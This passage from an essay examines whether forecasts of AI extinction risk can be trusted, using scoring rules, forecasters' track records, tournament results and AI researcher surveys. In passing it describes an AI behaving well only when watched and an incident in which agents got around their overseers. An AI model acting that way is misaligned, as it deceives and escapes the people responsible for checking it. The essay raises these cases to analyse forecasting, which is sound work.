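James Shanteau had reached a similar conclusion in 1992 by comparing professions. Earlier research had found good judgement among weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and test pilots, but poor judgement among parole officers, stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Shanteau attributed the difference more to the work than to the people. Livestock judges see similar cases repeatedly and can find out when they were wrong. Parole officers predict human behaviour, which is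 less regular, and often never learn what happened to the people they assessed.

From the 1980s until 2003, Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Specialists did no better on their own region than well-read experts from other fields. Events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

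Tetlock later ran the Good Judgment Project, which entered US government-funded forecasting tournaments and identified superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says this work showed that ordinary people could match experts in some fields and perhaps beat them. So Tetlock's earlier results do not mean that all political forecasting is hopeless. But forecasters in the tournaments mostly predicted events a few months away, and they learned their scores.

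The five questions about AI meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions to different degrees. Researchers who predict whether anyone will build superintelligence get good feedback on progress towards it, because new models come out every few months and tests soon show what they can do, but this feedback covers only the levels AI has already reached. Alignment researchers can see within hours whether a present system departs from its instructions, which helps them judge whether AI will have goals of its own and whether those goals will conflict with human interests. But a system that behaves well only because it expects to be observed would mislead them. Security specialists judging whether AI could prevail in a conflict can draw on attacks on networks, where they soon know whether an attack worked, but nobody has practised defending a civilisation against a cleverer opponent. Whether people will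 fail to stop such a system resembles the questions that Tetlock's experts answered badly.

Kahneman and Klein used the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some parts of a person's job but not others. People often don't notice where their skill ends, so they remain just as confident beyond it. A researcher who has been right for years about what the next model will do may feel just as sure about how governments will respond to it.

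### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single forecast it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of five days and another gives 60%, and it rains on four of them. The first has an average squared error of (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16 and the second (4 × 0.16 + 0.36)/5 = 0.20. A third forecaster, who said 100% every day, also gets 0.20, because one confident mistake adds as much to the total as the second forecaster's five smaller errors.

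The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and another at 1%. If the disaster does not happen, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but a single day's rain forecast can easily affect a forecaster's average score more than the gap between these scores does.

It is more sensitive to ask how probable each forecaster made the actual result. Suppose that 0.1% is correct and that a listener starts with no preference between the two. Each time a disaster fails to happen, the odds in favour of the better forecaster rise by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each time one does happen, they fall by a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale the average gain per question is

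0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.01) ≈ 0.00674.

To reach odds of 20 to 1, or about 95% certainty, the listener needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. At an average of 0.00674 per question, that takes about 445 questions, but the actual odds after 445 questions depend heavily on luck. There is a 64% chance that none of the 445 disasters happens, which would bring the odds to about 56 to 1. If exactly one happens, the odds are below 6 to 1.

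The questions also have to be independent. Nobody has 445 separate occasions on which AI might have caused a disaster of comparable size, and asking about the same possible disaster in 445 ways would not produce independent questions.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach much larger numbers with a different set-up. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never says less than 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure of seeing that the forecaster without this limit is better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

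Their numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and partly because they forecast different events, so luck on the ordinary ones hides the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of this luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation something like a hundred thousand events would be enough with the logarithmic score. If the questions were all about rare events, a few hundred might do. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call a habit of overestimating rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". This makes little practical difference for AI extinction, though, because nobody has even a few hundred suitable questions.

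The problem applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If the true figure is 1%, it takes about 213 independent questions on average to reach the same odds against someone who says 0.1%. Only an estimate of exactly zero is easy to penalize. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives no chance to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Prakash Narayanan's "literally zero" would get that penalty if he were wrong.

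Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this penalty encourages unsure forecasters to give a figure from the top of their range. The mathematics supports a milder version. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should report the average, about 1%. That is a hundred times the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the correct probability to use in a decision.

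### Predictions of when AI would arrive

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, and people have been making them since 1950. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 statements about the future of AI and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to interest people, though the forecaster might have retired before anyone could check.

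Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, and other writers have often repeated this as proof that AI researchers know no more about timing than anyone else. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at the prediction, and they accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people working on human-level AI expected it soonest, other AI researchers expected it later, and people outside the field mostly expected it later still.

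The corrected result shows that the groups differed, but not which was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. The difference may also reflect who chooses to work on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who believe the same.

### The records of particular people

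Individual records are harder to judge fairly, because someone has to choose which statements to count. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century American economic forecaster who tried to predict the economy with ideas from Newton's physics. His method worked poorly, but he advertised his successes heavily and prospered. An opponent who collects only a forecaster's failures also presents a misleading record.

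Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed Yudkowsky's record in a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought many people concerned about AI were giving Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight. Around the age of twenty, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules) to cause human extinction in the near future. A little later, he thought his own small team had a good chance of building human-level AI by about 2010. Garfinkel considered these two forecasts fairly clear failures. He called others more debatable, such as Yudkowsky's expectation that a small project with the right ideas could leap ahead of everyone else without vast computing power. The leading systems have instead come from large companies with enormous data centres, and several of those companies have stayed close to one another in capability.

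Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had disowned the early forecasts long before, and that few people should have to answer for everything they believed at twenty. They also objected that Garfinkel had left out the successes, especially that Yudkowsky took the dangers of AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. Both replies have some merit. The early forecasts are weak evidence of what he knows now, but they show that he has been confident before about an approaching extinction that did not come. His present argument also depends on how suddenly AI will become too powerful to correct, and his old expectation about a small project is directly relevant to that.

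A fairer test is a question that two people answered in advance. In 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky published estimates of the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least two. This is mild evidence about his judgement of AI's abilities, but not about whether such systems would kill anybody.

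Confident sceptics have been wrong too. In a 2022 podcast with Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so a system trained on text alone would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun could reply that a correct answer does not prove understanding, but his remark was wrong if taken as a forecast of what chatbots could say.

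Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI, makes a broader charge against Steven Pinker. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander writes that at each stage since GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker has seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. The letter is a poor substitute for a neutral review, because Alexander is an opponent attacking Pinker and also calls his public statements on AI "dishonorable". Pinker argues partly that intelligence is not a single quantity and that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, a position that better chatbots do not refute. Pinker (2026) continued the dispute in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* and distinguished AI safety from AI doom. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for remarks like Pinker's or LeCun's, because they contain no probabilities and few dates.

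The forecasts of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former MIT professor, are much easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every New Year since. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. He says the predictions have held up well, and that when he was wrong, he was more often too optimistic about how soon a technology would arrive. Anyone can check his grades against the original predictions. His record supports caution about how quickly robots and driverless cars spread, but, like Yudkowsky's success with the Olympiad, it doesn't test whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

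In April 2025, Alexander, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and three others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly improves itself to superintelligence. One of its two endings is human extinction. In early 2026, their group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify. At that rate, a development that the scenario places two years after its start would take about three. This is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast, though it was too fast. So far, only the early predictions about tests, money and computing power can be checked, and not the claim that the machines turn on people, which comes at the end of the scenario.

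### Superforecasters and specialists on the same questions

A tournament avoids much of the selection problem because everyone answers the same questions before anyone knows the results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how they did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

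Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too small a gap to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so knowledge or practice clearly helped.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to AI's eventual results on three written tests and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

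| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but still not well. On the Olympiad question, their Brier score was about 0.84 and the superforecasters' was about 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored a better 0.25. Each result favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. If the four results were independent, these factors would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four depended largely on how fast language models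 improved, and if they are treated as one result, they favour the experts by a factor of only about three.

Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which put them closer to the truth on AI but further from it on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore come from a habit of optimism about their own subject.

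Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would be right about extinction every year until extinction happened, so its success on ordinary questions is not a reason for reassurance.

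The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Taking a median cancels out errors only when they are in opposite directions, and nearly everyone had erred in the same direction on AI progress.

Following the people with the best records can make shared errors worse. *Track Records*, by the philosopher Alice Huang, describes a computer model in which simulated scientists estimate how strongly a coin favours heads. Each tosses the coin, and some interpret the results more accurately than others. They also see one another's complete prediction records and move their estimates towards the average estimate of those with the best records. In a comparison version, they rank one another but rely only on their own tosses. The community that followed its best forecasters ended up less accurate and worse at recognising its real experts,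 because it settled too early on the opinions of a few members.

The model is deliberately simple, and someone outside the community cannot make anyone's forecast worse by reading it. But the model gives a reason to ask whether even forecasters with good records reached their views independently.

### From predicting abilities to predicting harm

The institute also used the tournament to test whether more accurate forecasters hold a particular view of extinction risk. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so neither people who are alarmed about extinction nor people who are unworried can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

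The test is weak, however, because it had 38 questions and only some concerned AI. Luck therefore accounts for much of anyone's place in the ranking, which would hide a modest relationship. A clearer result may come in 2030 from one remaining question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result would favour the experts by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91) if he does not.

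Even if the answer were yes, it would not show who is right about extinction, because it would bear mainly on the first of the five questions. Similarly, predicting test scores well is good evidence of skill on that question but weak evidence of skill on the other four.

Forecasts of AI's effects can fail even when the forecast of its abilities is roughly right. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become very good at reading many scans, yet hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. Much of a radiologist's work involves other tasks, and hospitals change slowly. He misjudged how an ability would affect the world, and forecasts that AI will cause disaster depend on the same kind of judgement,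 as do forecasts that people will keep it under control.

Harford tells a similar story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. He writes that their total might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not thought seriously about whether the power would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in an AI forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure because the small print defined parity by results in graduate exams. But they thought they could learn so little about real work from such results that they could not even predict whether AI would replace workers.

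One way to test skill at forecasting harm is to start with smaller harms. Tetlock is involved in a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the damage that AI will do. The outcomes range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People will be around to check the forecasts of smaller losses, and Harford notes that we may learn something from those losses about larger ones. He reports that the project's forecast for the largest loss is a chance of less than 0.5% that AI causes it by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

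Forecasts of smaller losses reveal more about skill at forecasting the largest ones if both have the same causes. Faulty medical software might kill a thousand people without any system pursuing a goal of its own, so predicting such accidents well would show little about a forecaster's skill at predicting a takeover. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in is more relevant, although nobody died, because agents got around the people in charge. A record of forecasting many incidents of that kind would be the closest thing available to a test of skill on the second and fifth questions.

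### Whether extinction probabilities are worth anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that people may in principle give a probability to a unique event, but they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a number to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

Forecasters can estimate a risk from similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the class always depends partly on judgement, even for car insurance, and it is harder for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock suggested comparing it with other withdrawals from international agreements or other forced changes of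 currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

A forecaster can also use a tested theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often such objects arrive and how much damage they do, so scientists can calculate the risk from impacts larger than any they have observed, including one that could end a civilisation. No theory connects the known failures of AI to extinction in this way. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far shakier than the physics of asteroids. The estimate also doesn't address loss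 of control.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might support with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasts of rare events are hard to score, and that past forecasts were about subjects too different from extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

Tournament organisers have tried to avoid waiting for results by paying forecasters to predict one another's answers. The method, known as reciprocal scoring, worked about as well as ordinary scoring in a study of Covid policies. It relies on effort bringing forecasters closer to the truth, and therefore to each other. Narayanan and Kapoor object that extra effort will uncover little evidence about AI extinction, so the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the last published median. Estimates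 could then converge without anyone learning anything, much as opinions did in Alice Huang's model.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against any precise figure. Nobody has shown a method that could tell a 2% risk from a 6% one, and Karger, who runs forecasting studies, admits that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that if people must use these estimates, they should prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found domain experts to be less accurate. Later results have not supported that advice. On the questions resolved since then, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the experts were closer on AI progress.

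Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader of the 2024 essay raised a more serious difficulty by asking how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue the point in a later essay, and they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a principle about government, which others may reject, and it doesn't make a low estimate any better supported than a high one. Jensen Huang's estimate of zero also has no reference class, tested theory or relevant record to support it.

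Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in September 2026 because p(doom) had become so prominent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they add that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and that they consider numerical forecasts a good thing in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks specialists about the progress and effects of AI, and he calls it extremely valuable. Many of its questions have dates and observable answers, so it can build the kind of record that extinction forecasts lack. He and Kapoor want policymakers to understand that a p(doom), unlike most numerical forecasts policymakers see, does not come from a validated method.

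Katja Grace, who runs a large survey of AI researchers, largely agrees about reliability. She writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that there is little reason to think the researchers' forecasts are highly reliable. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway.

Grace's practical reason is that policy rests on guesses about the future whether or not anyone states them. A government that lets companies build AI as fast as they like is betting that the harms will be small or manageable, and one that slows them down is betting that the harms would outweigh the lost benefits. Grace would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whichever official makes the decision. Karger similarly says that once estimates are public, people can state whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters and what they think the forecasters missed.

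Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good across a wide range of possible risk levels, including negligible ones. That makes an exact number less necessary, but governments still have to guess. Some policies, such as halting development, make sense only if the risk is fairly high, and rejecting them also relies on a guess about the risk. The need to guess doesn't show that researchers' guesses are better than an official's.

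Grace's other reason does not depend on the forecasts being accurate. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may be badly wrong about the risk, but the answer is still good evidence that the researcher isn't calm about it. When many researchers answer that way, the claim is false. To measure how common such worry is, though, a survey has to reach researchers who are typical of their field.

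## What surveys of experts show

AI Impacts, which Grace leads, has come closest to a survey of that kind. It has asked nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It writes to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their fame or opinions. Earlier surveys used smaller and more mixed groups. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050.

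The 2023 survey is the best documented. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 took part, or 15%. Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the period:

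| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

Respondents also gave probabilities, totaling 100%, for five long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability for the worst outcome was again 5%, and the mean was 9%.

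### What a median of 5% conceals

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspaper headlines about these results in early January 2024 all said much the same thing, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines exaggerated, because the question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* wrongly called the 5% a mean. It was the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean was more than three times as high.

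If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 5%, their mean would be 16.3%, and the middle half of their answers would run from 1% to 20%. These figures are almost the same as the real ones for the first question. The median would also be 5% if all ten researchers had answered 5%, but only two of them did. Three think the risk is 1% or less, and one thinks disaster is likely.

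The real figures also show how worried the upper half must be. If half the respondents gave 5% or less, that half cannot average more than 5%. For the whole group to average 16.2%, the other half must average at least

(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 27.4%.

Many respondents thought one kind of outcome more likely but still gave some chance to the opposite extreme. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. A typical respondent therefore neither rules out disaster nor considers it nearly certain.

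### The later survey and the 10% in public debate

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies. On the question about future AI advances, which set no date, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives matching figures.

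The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two points. People like round numbers, so many answer exactly 5% or 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a fairly small share of people change their minds. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. Only the version with a median of 10% passed 50%. In 2024, across the three versions combined, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

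The new median happens to match the 10% figure that dominated the debate in September 2026. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) traces that figure to Hubinger, who gave it as the chance of extinction within the next decade. The survey question included disempowerment and set no deadline, so a researcher who answers 10% will usually think extinction by 2036 is less likely than that.

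The difference is probably large. In aggregate, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, six years after Hubinger's decade ends. Grace also says in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. Some wrote in other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. The survey therefore shows widespread concern about very bad outcomes, but it doesn't support Hubinger's estimate, which is much more alarming than the typical researcher's even though both people would say "10%".

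### The researchers who did not reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts could reach in 2023 did not take part, and neither did about 90% of those invited in 2024. If worried researchers were more likely than others to answer, the results would overstate how common worry is.

Grace replied to this criticism in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered respondents $50, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to answer. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Those who left could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit out of annoyance.

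Some people might still have recognised AI Impacts and guessed the subject. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different logos and affiliations, and the response rates showed no meaningful pattern, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 she asked people why they had declined. Only 12 explained, and two of them mentioned fearing the consequences of such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

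The known gaps in the sample affect the results in different directions. Women took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave a median risk of 10%, against 5% for those from North America and Europe, so their underrepresentation slightly lowers the overall result. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. But respondents can match the whole field in age, sex and country and still differ from it in opinion.

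If researchers who would give at least a 10% risk were twice as likely as everyone else to reply in 2024, they would make up about 34% of all those invited, compared with 51% of respondents. Their odds among respondents were 0.51/0.49, or 1.04, and halving this gives 0.52, which is a share of 0.52/1.52. The median would fall below 10%, but a third of the field would still see at least a 10% risk. About 760 published researchers gave such an answer, which is enough to refute the claim that no one who works in AI is worried, even if nobody else in the field agreed with them.

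The 2023 survey has also attracted suspicion because Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, paid for it. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any one funder. This is a fair point about her incentives, but a better protection against bias is that anyone can read the questions and look for faults in them.

### The wording of the question

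The wording of the question affected the answers. The second question in the first table asks only about disasters caused by a failure to control AI, which is one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster, so its probability cannot be higher than the first question's. Yet the people who were asked the second question gave a higher median and a higher mean. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same thing happened in 2022, when the mean was 20.5% for the narrower question and 15.7% for the broader one. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the disaster easier to picture.

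The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% in the question about five outcomes, compared with 14% to 19% for the other questions, even though nearly all the same people answered both kinds. The mean should have been at least as high as for the others, unless respondents expected weaker AI to cause the disaster, because they had to assume that extremely capable AI exists, which should raise the risk, and "extremely bad" may include more than extinction and disempowerment. Respondents may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

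Forecasts of dates depend on wording even more. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents also put the date for tasks 17 years away when asked for the year matching a given probability, and 34 years away when asked for the probability by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects of this size among the limitations of expert surveys.

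The difference between 5% and 10% therefore means little, but the median has been at least 5% for every version of the question and in every year of the survey. Grace told New Scientist that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was more telling than the exact percentage, in remarks quoted by the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

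### People who are not used to small probabilities

People's estimates of the risk from AI may depend on how they are asked to express them. Someone who thinks a disaster extremely unlikely may write "5%" because it looks like a small number, although it means one chance in twenty. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk from AI as one chance in some number. These graduates' answers were lower than those of people asked simply for a percentage by a factor of nearly a million, which is about the difference between 5% and one in twenty million.

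Grace doubts that this explains her results. She argues that a researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or more, and it would be odd if all of them had tiny risks in mind. Her first argument works only for people who already have a number in mind. Someone with only a vague sense that disaster is unlikely has to pick a figure on the spot, and the form of the question may affect which one they pick. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, so the effect on them is likely to be smaller, but it could still exist. AI Impacts could test this by giving half of a future sample the lightning example.

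Until then, some of the statistics are more reliable than others. If everyone in the imaginary group of ten who gave 5% or less really meant zero, the median would drop from 5% to zero, but the mean would fall only from 16.3% to 15%, and the share giving at least 10% would stay at four in ten. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the typical researcher sees a substantial risk much more than the claim that many researchers do.

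### Respondents who have thought little about it

AI Impacts asked people how much thought they had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, the median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Grace argues from this that committed worriers did not produce the result, since people who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote it.

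Her argument succeeds, but if people who have barely thought about the question give the same median as everyone else, the 5% can't owe much to expertise on it. It may be the answer technically educated people give about any frightening and unfamiliar possibility.

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the danger gave an extremely bad outcome a median chance of 9%. Either thinking about the danger makes people more worried, or worried people think about it more, and the survey doesn't show which. The medians are a safer guide than two percentages in the 2024 preprint that appear to be stronger evidence of a difference. It reports that 71% of this group, and 34% of those who had thought little about the danger, gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. These percentages are hard to believe, because the two groups would then contain nearly everyone in the survey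 who gave at least 10%, leaving almost none among the roughly 1,000 who had thought about it "a moderate amount".

### Probability and priority

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't show that the other 97% consider the risk negligible, because an open question measures what comes to mind first, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about the many other harms AI already causes. Grace points out that only 4% of those invited answered the survey, so doubts about non-response apply to it at least as much as to her own survey.

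Her own surveys give a similar ranking. In 2024, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In 2023, more than half thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues also asked about eleven traits that some advanced systems might have by 2043. Over 80% thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave less than even odds to only one trait, taking action to gain power, which most arguments that AI could cause human extinction depend on.

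Policy preferences do not follow simply from risk estimates either. When AI Impacts asked experts in 2024 which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the present one. They agreed much more on safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritise more.

### How the choice of experts changes the answer

Other organisers have chosen their experts differently, and most have also asked about a different event.

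| Date | Population | Size | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Authors at leading AI conferences and a journal (AI Impacts) | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Published 2025 | Published AI researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Over 4,000 | Main concern, in their own words | 3% named existential risk |
| Published 2025 | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Over 300 | AI solves one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 | Middle half of answers from 30% to 81% |
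| February 2026 | Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Published 2026 | International AI experts (MIT Delphi study) | 272 | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| October 2026 | AI researchers (Cybernews) | 103 | Catastrophe caused by AI this century | Over four in ten gave at least 10% |

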